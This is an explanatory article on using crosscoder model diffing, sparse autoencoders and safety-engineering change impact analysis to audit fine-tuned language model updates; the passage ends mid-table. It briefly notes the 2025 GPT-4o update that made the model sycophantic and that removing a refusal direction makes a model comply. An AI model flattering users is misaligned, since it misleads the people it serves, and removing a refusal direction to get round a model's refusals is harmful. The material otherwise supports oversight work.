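# Crosscoder Model Diffing as Change Analysis for Updated AI Models

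## Background: model features, fine-tuning and failure analysis

Model diffing is the search for differences between two neural networks, usually two versions of the same one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as trying to find internal parts that only one model has, or that both have but use differently.

Developers need change analysis when they change a model after assessing it. Suppose a company has tested a language model for a medical help line and recorded which questions the model answers wrongly, when it refuses, and which safeguards catch the errors. The company then fine-tunes the model to give shorter answers, which means training it further on a smaller body of text. It must now work out which of its earlier findings still hold. Repeating every test takes time and money, and the tests may be the wrong ones for the new version. Anthropic's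 *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that people write the benchmarks, so the benchmarks cover only risks somebody has already thought of.

Software engineers in this position would read the diff, the list of lines that differ between two versions of a program. Anthropic gives the example of a programmer who reviews 50 changed lines instead of auditing a million. Anyone who holds both versions of a language model can similarly subtract the old weights (the numbers that training sets) from the new ones. But there are billions of weights, fine-tuning can shift nearly all of them slightly, and a single weight has no meaning that a reviewer could check. A readable diff needs larger, meaningful units that an analyst can find in both versions.

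### Activations and the residual stream

Researchers look for such units in the model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

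vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + MLP update

This running sum is called the residual stream, and its values as the model processes a text are called activations. Activations change with each input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can examine what has been added to it by a given layer, and do the same for a second version of the model on the same text.

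### Stages of training

Developers train language models in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with a list of further questions. Chat fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations, and usually on human ratings of its answers, until it responds as an assistant and declines certain requests. Later post-training includes reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming tasks, safety training, and updates to a model already in use.

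Each training stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so the two versions have the same architecture and probably share much of their internal structure. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) cite several results which suggest that fine-tuned models largely reuse their base model's mechanisms. They therefore hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves the rest mostly unchanged, which must be roughly true for diffing to be attractive.

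Most published experiments compare a base model with its chat-tuned descendant. Engineers usually deal with a later and smaller step, from one deployed model to its update. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. Anthropic suggests that a diff against the previous version might have revealed the change before release. This is conjecture, since at the time of writing its researchers had not yet applied their tool to frontier models.

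### Superposition, or why neurons make poor components

A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector. Some neurons respond to only one concept, such as the colour blue, so a reviewer could label that neuron "blue" and check whether fine-tuning had altered it. Most neurons in language models are harder to use as units of comparison because they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which is called polysemanticity.

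A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover them. One network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more features in the same two dimensions, along overlapping directions. This overlap makes one active feature look like a weak activation of its neighbours. However, rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step at the output can filter out small amounts of noise. Networks without that step never stored more features than they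 had dimensions.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in language models a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks that have room for every feature. The case against treating neurons as components holds whether or not large models use superposition. In the residual stream, no operation singles out individual coordinates, so one could rotate the coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that computes the same thing with entirely different "neurons". A reviewer would therefore learn almost nothing from a report that a particular coordinate had changed.

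### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts correspond to directions, and only a few are active at any moment, it should be possible to recover the directions from enough recorded activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network designed to do this at one place in one model. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by multiplying each active feature's decoder vector by that feature's activation and adding the results. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary, and it has many more entries than the activation vector has coordinates.

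An invented example with four coordinates and a dictionary of ten features shows the arithmetic. While processing a question in French about a recipe, the model has the activation vector (3.6, 2.3, 0.8, 1.7). The encoder gives seven features an activation of zero and the other three the values below.

| Feature | Activation | Decoder vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in French | 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) |
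| A question | 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Cooking | 3 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | (2.4, 0, 0, 1.8) |
| Sum | | | (3.6, 2.2, 0.8, 1.8) |

The first coordinate, 3.6, mixes cooking with French, so it cannot be interpreted on its own. The sum also differs from the true vector by (0, 0.1, 0, −0.1). Real SAEs leave such a remainder too, and in change analysis, a change that lies in the remainder does not appear among the features.

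Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

(squared reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards sparsity, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. In the example, the error term is 0.02 and the activations sum to 6. Counting the active features would penalize them more directly, but a count gives training no slope to follow. The SAE could reduce the sum without becoming sparser by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate, so designers usually fix the decoder vectors at length 1. The penalty also tends to push activations below their proper values. Some newer designs drop it and keep only a set number of the strongest activations.

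The SAE learns its entries without a predefined list of concepts. After training, an analyst or another language model examines the texts on which an entry is most active and writes a label for it. A feature, in this sense, is a learned direction that represents one concept or function. Many papers call it a latent.

Feature labels can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with "s" that does not activate on "short", because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several. The most awkward defect for anyone comparing versions is that two SAEs that differ only in their random initialization can learn substantially different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur, and that frequent and semantically clear features are the most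 stable. An analyst who trained one SAE on the old version and another on the new one would therefore find many differences that fine-tuning had not caused.

### Steering

A label describes when a feature is active, but does not establish that the feature affects the model's behaviour. Experimenters test this by steering: they add or subtract a multiple of the feature's decoder vector in the residual stream while the model runs, and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

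The technique also works with directions from other sources. To find a direction for refusal, researchers take the model's average activations on prompts it refuses and subtract its average activations on comparable prompts it answers. Adding this direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes the model more likely to comply.

Barez and colleagues recommend three checks before treating an SAE feature as a meaningful unit: removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the corresponding behaviour, and the effect should not extend to other concepts. A feature can fail the first check just because another feature carries the same concept. Even when an intervention succeeds, the direction may not work on a different set of prompts, and the intervention may act through several features at once. Steering is evidence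 that a direction influences behaviour, but it does not explain how the model produces that behaviour.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers in other industries have long kept records of what each part of a system does and how it can go wrong, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one standard way to make them. PTC's *FMEA Overview*, a software vendor's guide, describes breaking a system down to identify what can fail, how and why, and what the failure would do to the system. The analyst starts at the lowest level of interest, such as a single part or process step, and works upwards. One row for a pump in a factory's cooling system might read as follows.

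| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the pump | Effect on the system | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft seal | Leaks | Worn sealing face | Loses water and pressure | Machine overheats and shuts down | Moisture sensor; weekly inspection | Replace seal every 12 months |

Hazard logs and safety cases build on the rows of an FMEA table. A hazard log is a continually updated list of everything that could cause harm, with the causes, controls, supporting evidence and current status of each item. A safety case is the argument, based on that evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If it includes the claim that the machine cannot overheat without warning, that claim may depend on the moisture sensor, and therefore on the row for the shaft seal. A hazard record is a single entry in an FMEA table or hazard log.

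The structure depends on components keeping their identity. When the factory fits a seal of a different material, the engineer finds the shaft seal's row and follows the references to every claim that relied on it. The rows for the bearings and the motor can stay as they are unless the new seal affects them. If every repair came with a new parts list, and nobody could match the old parts to the new ones, the old records would be useless even where the machine had not changed.

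Language models have no ready-made list of parts at a useful level of detail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) as "AI-FMEA" and sorts failures by origin, such as data, models, tools, operating environments and organisational processes. Its model failures include brittleness, shortcut learning and hallucination. These categories still apply after an update, but they are so broad that almost any fine-tuning run could affect all of them, and the engineer would have to review every row of the FMEA table again.

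Features look like a finer list of items for an FMEA. Each ideally represents a single concept. An analyst can record when a feature is active and use steering to gather some evidence of its effects for the effect columns of an FMEA row. This use of features is inferred from interpretability research and is not established engineering practice. It also raises the problem of identity, since a feature found at one point in a model's training "has no automatic counterpart at another", as Barez and colleagues warn.

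### The origin of model diffing

Programmers review a program by its latest changes, and one might similarly review a model's safety by asking how it differs from a version already in use. Lindsey and colleagues trace this idea, to the best of their knowledge, to the OpenAI Clarity team in 2018, before researchers had the methods they now use for it. Chris Olah was on that team and is also an author of the 2024 paper, so the date is first-hand. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a forum post from November 2019, Evan Hubinger described model diffing as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts. He had a slightly different use in mind, which was to let a human overseer follow how a model was changing during training.

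In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that learns from the activations of two models together. Each feature has one activation, which both models share, and a separate decoder vector for each model. A single feature can therefore apply to both the old and new versions, so the analyst does not have to match features from two separately trained dictionaries. Lindsey and colleagues called their note preliminary and asked readers to treat it like results presented at a lab meeting.

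## What safety engineering requires when a component is modified

When engineers modify a system that they have already assessed, they carry out a change impact analysis to work out what the modification can affect and which safety evidence they must renew. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, quote the definition from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. It requires the analyst to determine how a change to one function or component will affect others, both in the same system and in other systems, so the analysis also covers parts that the engineers did not modify.

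### The steps of a change impact analysis

Suppose the leak alarm on the factory's cooling pump runs on software. Brief splashes keep setting it off, so an engineer proposes changing one number so that the software averages moisture readings over ten seconds instead of two. The analysis would go roughly as follows.

1. Change request: the engineer writes down the proposed change, the reason for it and the hazards it might affect.
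2. Affected items: these are the averaging function, its documentation and its tests.
3. Dependants: the automatic shutdown uses the same averaged reading, so it will now react later too.
4. Invalidated evidence: an earlier test measured how quickly the machine stops after a leak, and its result describes the old software.
5. Re-verification: the engineer tests the averaging function, repeats the shutdown test, and reruns older tests to check that nothing else has broken, which is known as regression testing.
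6. Updated safety case: the new stopping time replaces the old one, and the hazard record for the shaft seal now cites it.

The change could do harm by affecting the shutdown, which nobody had asked to change. The engineer found the problem because a document recorded that the shutdown uses the averaged reading.

Myklebust and colleagues, who write for makers of railway signalling and industrial control systems, consider such records the most important thing to have in place. Their procedure starts from traceability information, the recorded links between requirements, code, tests and earlier analyses such as an FMEA. They warn that the analysis becomes extremely difficult and costly without these links and the documents behind them. They also want the analyst to consider the risk of leaving the system unchanged, since it may have a known fault.

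The standards that Myklebust and colleagues studied require an impact analysis but give no guidance on how to do one. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has published standards for FMEA and several other techniques, but none for impact analysis. In practice, the developer and the assessor, who judges whether the product complies, agree case by case on what is needed. An assessor could therefore accept a new kind of evidence, such as a model diff, if it is convincing. Myklebust and colleagues know of inadequate reports that delayed products by months or years, and of products that never gained approval.

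### What the main standards ask for

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software, and clause 7.8 of its 2010 edition covers modification. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) turns the clause into checklists for assessors. A modification may start only with an authorised request. The developer must then analyse its impact on safety and document the result, including which area of the software will change, which documents need updating and which development phases are affected. If the modification affects safety, the project must return to an appropriate earlier phase and proceed from there.

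The checklists include re-verifying the changed and affected modules, running regression tests and revalidating the complete system. The final record must link the modification request to the impact analysis, the version history and the new test results. The association wrote this guidance for software inside devices such as pressure transmitters and industrial controllers, which are far simpler than a language model.

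The guidance also grades the rigour of evidence, following an informative annex of IEC 61508. The lowest grade, R1, covers evidence with few or no objective acceptance criteria, such as tests chosen by judgement. R2 requires objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as the measured share of code that the tests exercise. R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The standard assigns safety functions to integrity levels from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The annex recommends at least R1 for levels 1 and 2, R2 where available for level 3, and the highest available grade for level 4. An analyst's opinion that two versions of a model look alike would be R1 evidence at best.

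Car makers have their own standard, ISO 26262. Its part on supporting processes, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), sets out the steps of change management in clause 8: planning, change requests, analysis of each request, evaluation, and implementation and documentation. Clause 14 separately covers reusing a component based on its service record. The chip-design company Synopsys' web page *Change Management with Impact Analysis During Safety-Critical IP and SoC Development* explains that impact analysis applies to an individual element when an engineer modifies or reuses it. The engineer checks whether the element still meets its safety requirements in the setting where it will operate.

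A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals directly with AI in cars. Clause 14.8.3 groups retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment together. Clause 14.5 covers continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, so the argument is reviewed on a schedule as well as after a modification.

### Flagging evidence by version number

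A safety case may cite a large number of tests and analyses, and engineers have traditionally checked by hand which of them a change invalidates. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose to automate part of this check. They attach an input manifest to each item of evidence, which lists everything that went into producing it, with version numbers:

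manifest = {(artefact 1, version 1), (artefact 2, version 2), ...}

An item of evidence is out of date if any artefact in its manifest has a newer version. The annotations also include the evidence's own version number, the development phase it came from and the clause of the standard that requires it.

One example is a system that monitors fuel in heavy road vehicles. Running out of fuel stops the engine, which powers the steering and brakes. The software design had five concurrent parts, called threads, and a model checker (a program that explores the possible states of a design) had shown that they could not block one another indefinitely. In the scenario, an engineer removes the thread that estimates the fuel level and moves its tasks into the thread that issues warnings. The engineer updates the part of the safety argument about what those threads do, but could easily overlook the model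 checker's result, which sits elsewhere in the argument. The result's manifest lists the older design, so a tool would flag the result as suspect.

If the inputs also had manifests, the check could trace indirect dependencies. Suppose an FMEA uses a failure rate from a durability test, and a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident) uses results from the FMEA. If the durability test changed, the tool would flag the fault tree too.

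Jaradat and Graydon had not implemented the method or studied whether it was worth the effort. The method also cannot distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one, since correcting a spelling mistake raises the version number just as a new design does. An engineer still has to examine every flagged item.

### Querying the safety case

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) try to test whether a change matters. They consider a driverless vehicle that carries goods around a factory and brakes when a machine-learning component detects an obstacle. A safety case that holds in one factory may fail in another with narrower corridors or faster vehicles.

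The method turns each piece of evidence into a logical formula or a measurable quantity, and attaches descriptive tags to it. For instance, the safety case might claim that a false alarm, in which the vehicle brakes for an obstacle that does not exist, slows the work down but endangers nobody. In simplified form, the formula behind the claim is:

if (gap to the vehicle behind ≥ that vehicle's braking distance) and (a false alarm triggers a stop), then (gap > 0 until the front vehicle has stopped)

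The formula's tags include "false positive", "rear-agent" and "braking distance". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicles behind need 4 metres to stop and always stay at least 5 metres back. The factory then buys heavier vehicles that need 6 metres. A query for "braking distance" retrieves the formula and any other evidence with that tag. When the engineer enters the new value, the first condition fails because 5 is less than 6. The engineer can no longer treat false alarms as harmless in the safety case, even though nobody has changed the machine-learning component.

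If the query shows that all the evidence remains valid, the engineer changes the stored values and closes the task. If some of it is no longer valid, the team tries to make it valid again, for example by collecting more data to improve the component. Sometimes the structure of the argument no longer fits. Cheng and colleagues give the example of replacing object detection, which puts boxes around objects, with segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category. The two functions make different kinds of error, so people have to rework the argument.

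Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that highlights invalid evidence in red, but they do not report how often its queries miss affected items. A missing tag would be enough to hide one. They acknowledge that the argument itself may have gaps and suggest also repeating some of the original tests.

### Keeping the argument separate from the component

Another strategy is to write the safety case so that a new component disturbs as little of it as possible. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, do this with ISCaP, a template for the perception components of self-driving cars. Its top claim sets an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by a perception error. The template divides this limit among dangerous situations and, within each situation, multiplies three quantities:

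probability of a crash = how often the situation arises × how often the component makes the dangerous errors in it × how often those errors lead to a crash

Their case study involves a car approaching a stopped vehicle, with a detector that processes ten frames of laser-scanner data per second. The car's tracking software drops the vehicle ahead only after nine consecutive missed frames, and a crash then requires five more frames without braking. The detector must therefore miss the vehicle in at least 14 of the approach's frames, which number at most 55. The researchers measured how often the detector misses the vehicle in a single frame, added a margin for sampling error, and calculated the probability of 14 or more misses.

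| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two bounds by the shares of scenes gives about 0.0001. The researchers assume that the situation accounts for 0.0022 of driving moments and, to be cautious, that every such run of errors ends in a crash. The final bound for this one hazard is 0.00000022 in any tenth of a second. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of it, even though the detector missed fewer vehicles in them, because a sample of 67 frames leaves so much uncertainty.

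When developers retrain the detector, they measure its miss rates again on the same test frames and recalculate the figures that depend on them. The claims, the formulas and the share of crowded scenes stay the same. Salay and colleagues note one exception: if the car avoids busy roads because its detector performs poorly there, a new detector might change how often the car encounters crowded scenes.

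This approach does not require anyone to know what changed inside the component. A developer of the medical help line could similarly keep a fixed list of dangerous errors, with a set of test questions for each, and rerun the questions after every update. Rerunning them gives more direct evidence of dangerous errors than inspecting the model's features does, which may be the strongest argument against investing in model diffs for safety.

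But the list of errors must suit the new version as well as the old one. In their case study, Salay and colleagues consider only missed vehicles and assume that the car perceives everything else about a detected vehicle correctly. A retrained detector might detect the stopped vehicle but place it in the next lane. Its miss rate would be excellent, and the calculation would not reveal the error. Salay and colleagues also treat misses in different frames as independent, which they admit is wrong for unusual-looking cars. Listing the possible errors is much harder for a language model than for a vehicle detector, because users can ask anything.

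### Changed machine-learning parts in a safety case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems on behalf of Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. In their template for change, they assume that existing procedures are adequate for conventional components. For machine-learning components, they consider it almost certain that developers will need additional checks to confirm that the change is correct and has introduced no unintended behaviour. They expect regression tests to show that a retrained component performs as well as its predecessor.

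A regression test of this kind can miss important changes if it compares only total scores. Suppose the old help-line model and the new one each answer 950 of 1,000 medical questions correctly. The new model may get 30 questions right that the old one got wrong, and fail 30 that the old one got right. If the new failures concern drug interactions, the update is dangerous even though the score is the same. Comparing the answers one by one would reveal these failures, but only for questions in the test set.

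Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt a claim in the safety case a "defeater". One defeater is that developers may struggle to trace changes in a machine-learning component to requirements, for which Bloomfield and colleagues suggest compensating with more testing. Another is that there may be no practicable way to control such changes, for which they recommend releasing the new version in a limited capacity first and expanding in stages. They accept that re-verification may not remove the doubt, in which case their template leaves the defeater visible in the argument.

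Staged release limits how many people are exposed to a fault, but it does not protect those who receive the update first. It also leaves two versions running at the same time for a while. The templates call for evidence that the versions interact safely, which matters more for vehicles on the same road than for separate conversations with a chatbot. Bloomfield and colleagues, like Myklebust and colleagues, add that refusing an update may be riskier than accepting it, for example when the current version has a critical flaw.

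### Why fine-tuning strains these methods

Change impact analysis depends on being able to locate the change. The pump engineer could point to the averaging function and trace its connections. After fine-tuning, an engineer would have to list the whole model under "affected items".

The version check fails for the same reason. Every behavioural test result for a language model depends on the weights, so its manifest would list them. After one round of fine-tuning, the tool would correctly flag every result, but this wouldn't show the developer where to look first. The tool could be selective only if the manifests listed something smaller than the whole model, and features are the obvious candidates.

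Even a developer who knew which features had changed would have no record of which behaviours depend on them. The developers of the pump software wrote its connections down, or could recover them from the code. Nobody designed the connections inside a language model, so an analyst has to discover them by experiment. Tagging test results does not solve this. A developer could tag a result "emergency advice" but would not know to search for that tag after training the model to be brief, even though the new model might shorten an answer about chest pain by leaving out the instruction to call an ambulance.

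Timing is also a difficulty, because IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of the proposed modification before anyone carries it out. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model can specify the training examples and the intended result, but not the internal change, which does not exist until training has finished. A model diff therefore belongs between training and release. The order of steps in ISO/PAS 8800 is workable, with revalidation and reapproval after retraining. The developer would need one review before training to decide whether the change is worth attempting, and another afterwards to decide whether the result is acceptable.

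A cautious developer can treat the model as a single modified part and repeat the entire assessment. The standards permit this, and the 61508 Association's list already includes revalidation of the complete system. A diff is therefore useful only if it justifies repeating fewer tests or points to hazards that the existing tests do not cover.

### Five criteria for judging a change analysis

The sources above suggest five things that a change analysis should achieve. The table summarizes them as criteria for judging model diffing, though no standard sets them out in this form. The last column describes what would count as success for a fine-tuned language model.

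| Criterion | Basis | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Find what changed | The 61508 Association requires the analysis to identify the area of the software to be changed | A list of differences specific enough to test, from a method with a known success rate on changes planted for the purpose |
| Show what did not | Bloomfield and colleagues ask for evidence that no unintended behaviour has appeared | An upper limit on what the method could have missed, low enough for the hazard in question |
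| Trace the effects | IEC 61508 defines impact analysis by the effects on other functions and components | For each important difference, experiments that show which behaviours it alters, including ones outside the purpose of the update |
| Decide which evidence to renew | Jaradat and Graydon and Cheng and colleagues link each item of evidence to what it depends on | A rule, written before the analysis, that marks every earlier result as "keep" or "renew" and gives a reason |
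| Be repeatable and recorded | The 61508 Association requires traceable, version-controlled records | A second analyst who follows the record reaches the same decisions |

Showing what did not change is harder than finding what did. An analyst who discovers a new feature for flattery has learned something useful even if the method overlooks half of all changes. An analyst who finds nothing has learned very little unless the method rarely misses anything. One way to measure this is to plant known changes in a model and count how many the method detects. If it finds all *n* of them, the highest miss rate *p* still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies:

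(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With 20 planted changes, *p* is about 14%. Reducing it to 1% requires finding all of about 300 planted changes. Both figures assume that the planted changes resemble those that real fine-tuning produces, which is difficult to establish. A measured rate with a target set in advance is the kind of objective criterion that R2 calls for.

A diff that finds only some of the changes can justify adding tests, but it may not be good enough to justify dropping them. If it turns up a feature related to drug doses, the developer can write new questions about doses, and a false alarm wastes only some time. To drop a test, the developer needs evidence that nothing relevant to it has changed, because a missed change could lead to someone being injured.

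The features in a dictionary depend partly on its random starting point, so repeatability has to cover that randomness. Recording the starting point would make the calculation reproducible but would not show that the findings are real. A stricter test is to repeat the analysis from several starting points and require that it lead to the same decisions about which evidence to renew, even if individual features vary.

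## Training a crosscoder on two versions of a model

After fine-tuning its model, the help-line company has two versions to compare and can start on the first criterion, finding what changed. An analyst using a crosscoder would follow these steps.

1. Choose a layer: the analyst picks one point in the residual stream, usually near the middle of the network, and uses the same point in both versions.
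2. Choose the text: it must contain situations in which the versions might differ. For the help line, this means medical questions and answers as well as ordinary prose.
3. Run both versions on the same tokens: each token yields a pair of activation vectors. Both versions process a fixed text instead of generating their own answers, because otherwise the vectors in a pair would belong to different words.
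4. Normalise the activations: the analyst rescales each version's vectors so that both have a similar typical length.
5. Train the crosscoder: it learns features that rebuild both vectors in each pair.
6. Sort the features: the analyst compares the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors, then examines the texts on which the exclusive features are most active.

Normalisation stops the version with longer vectors from dominating the training error. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer separately for this reason when they trained a crosscoder on several layers of one model, and the same reasoning applies to two versions. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has larger activations than the base model. This shifted the features that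 both versions share towards the chat side. The analyst should also record the scaling factors, because rescaling hides the change when a new version amplifies all its activations.

### The encoder, the two reconstructions and the loss

For each token, call the old version's activation vector a(old) and the new version's a(new). The encoder combines them into a single activation for each feature i:

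fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ(old) · a(old) + eᵢ(new) · a(new) + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ(old) and eᵢ(new) are the feature's encoder vectors, and bᵢ is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The decoder then rebuilds each version's vector from these activations:

â(old) = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(old) + c(old)

â(new) = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(new) + c(new)

The vectors c(old) and c(new) are the same for every token. Training minimises a loss that extends the SAE's to two versions:

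loss = ‖a(old) − â(old)‖² + ‖a(new) − â(new)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(old)‖ + ‖dᵢ(new)‖)

The double bars denote the length, or norm, of a vector. Lindsey and colleagues wrote the loss for any number of layers or models. The form for two models, with the constant λ, follows *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), a later note from the same team at Anthropic.

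In an invented example with two-coordinate vectors, both versions process a question about a sore throat. The old version's vector is (2.0, 0.1) and the new version's is (2.1, 1.5). Two features are active.

| Feature | Activation | Old decoder vector | New decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Keep the answer short | 1.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

If the constants are zero, the reconstructions are (2, 0) and (2, 1.5), each with a squared error of 0.01. The penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) + 1.5 × (0 + 1) = 5.5. With λ = 0.01, the loss is 0.02 + 0.055 = 0.075. The second feature contributes only to the new version's reconstruction. A concept that fine-tuning introduced should end up as a feature of this kind because, as *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* explains, it is never needed to reconstruct the base model's vectors.

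### Why the loss favours exclusive features

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors. A more obvious choice would be to penalise the length of the two vectors joined together, √(‖dᵢ(old)‖² + ‖dᵢ(new)‖²), as an ordinary SAE trained on joined activations would.

Suppose a feature's decoder vectors have lengths of 0.2 (old) and 1.0 (new). Shortening the old one to zero reduces the separate sum from 1.2 to 1.0, but reduces the joint length only from 1.02 to 1.00. As the old vector gets shorter, further shortening has almost no effect on the joint length, but still reduces the separate sum by the full amount. Training with the separate sum therefore tends to remove a decoder vector that contributes little. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that penalising the joint length does not produce exclusive features.

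Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the joint length gives a better balance between accuracy and the number of active features, so it may be preferable when nobody needs to find version-specific features. The separate sum can also remove a feature's small but real contribution to the old version, so the feature wrongly appears exclusive to the new one. Many newer crosscoders replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and largely avoids this problem.

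Researchers also use "crosscoder" for dictionaries trained with other losses. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), a comparison of two dictionary designs, describes a crosscoder that penalises only the feature activations, not the decoder lengths. That loss does not itself favour exclusive features, so analysts should check which loss each paper used before comparing counts of these features.

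### The relative decoder norm

After training, the analyst measures how exclusive each feature is by its relative decoder norm:

R = ‖d(new)‖ / (‖d(old)‖ + ‖d(new)‖)

A value near 1 means the feature rebuilds only the new version, a value near 0 only the old one, and 0.5 both equally. With lengths of 0.2 and 1.0, R = 1.0 / 1.2 = 0.83. Minder and colleagues use a rescaled difference instead:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d(new)‖ − ‖d(old)‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

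The same feature then scores ½ × (1 + 0.8 / 1.0) = 0.90. The scales match at 0, 0.5 and 1 and differ everywhere else. The table compares them for a new decoder vector of length 1.

| Length of old decoder vector | Relative decoder norm R | Rescaled difference Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Thresholds from different papers are therefore not interchangeable. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, so the old vector can be up to a fifth as long as the new one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require R to exceed 0.95, so the old vector must be less than about a nineteenth as long as the new one. The feature in the second row of the table is exclusive by the first rule but not by the second.

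Papers also differ in which version they put in the numerator. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a value near 1 marks a feature of the base model, the opposite of the convention here. The simplest safeguard is to record both lengths for every feature, so later analysts can apply any threshold.

### The first diff: Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm: a large group shared by both models and two small groups, each exclusive to one model and containing between four and five thousand features. Almost all the features they classed as shared had decoder vectors pointing in nearly the same direction in both models, which suggests that they represent the same concept in each.

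Lindsey and colleagues found that several of the features exclusive to the base model represented conversations between a human and an assistant that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. However, they admit that they cherry-picked these examples and that most exclusive features were not easy to interpret. A safety engineer would have received a list of at least 8,000 differences and would have found it hard to write tests for most of them, because they had no usable label.

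A few thousand shared features had decoder vectors that pointed in unrelated or partly opposite directions in the two versions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these existing concepts in new ways, but they did not investigate. An analyst who sorts features by vector length alone would label these "unchanged", so the analyst also needs to compare directions, especially when a hazard record refers to such a feature.

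The nearly equal numbers of old-only and new-only features are also puzzling, since there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many concepts as it adds. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the same symmetry in other pairs of Anthropic models. They then built artificial activations with known numbers of exclusive features, and the crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions. They tentatively suggest that both versions have a concept but use it in slightly different contexts, so the crosscoder learns one exclusive feature for each version. If so, one modified concept appears as both a removal and an addition, and counting exclusive features overstates the number of changes.

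### An open replication on Gemma 2 2B

In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and published the trained crosscoder. It had 16,384 features and was trained on activations from the residual stream entering layer 14, over 400 million tokens. They again found three groups of features, and the vast majority of shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models. The two model-specific groups were less equal in size than in the original experiment, with about 225 features for the chat version and 60 for the base model. They could not say whether Gemma or their training setup caused this difference.

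Minder and colleagues later trained a crosscoder on the same two models with the same kind of penalty. They recorded the vector that leaves layer 13 and enters layer 14.

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Kissane and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
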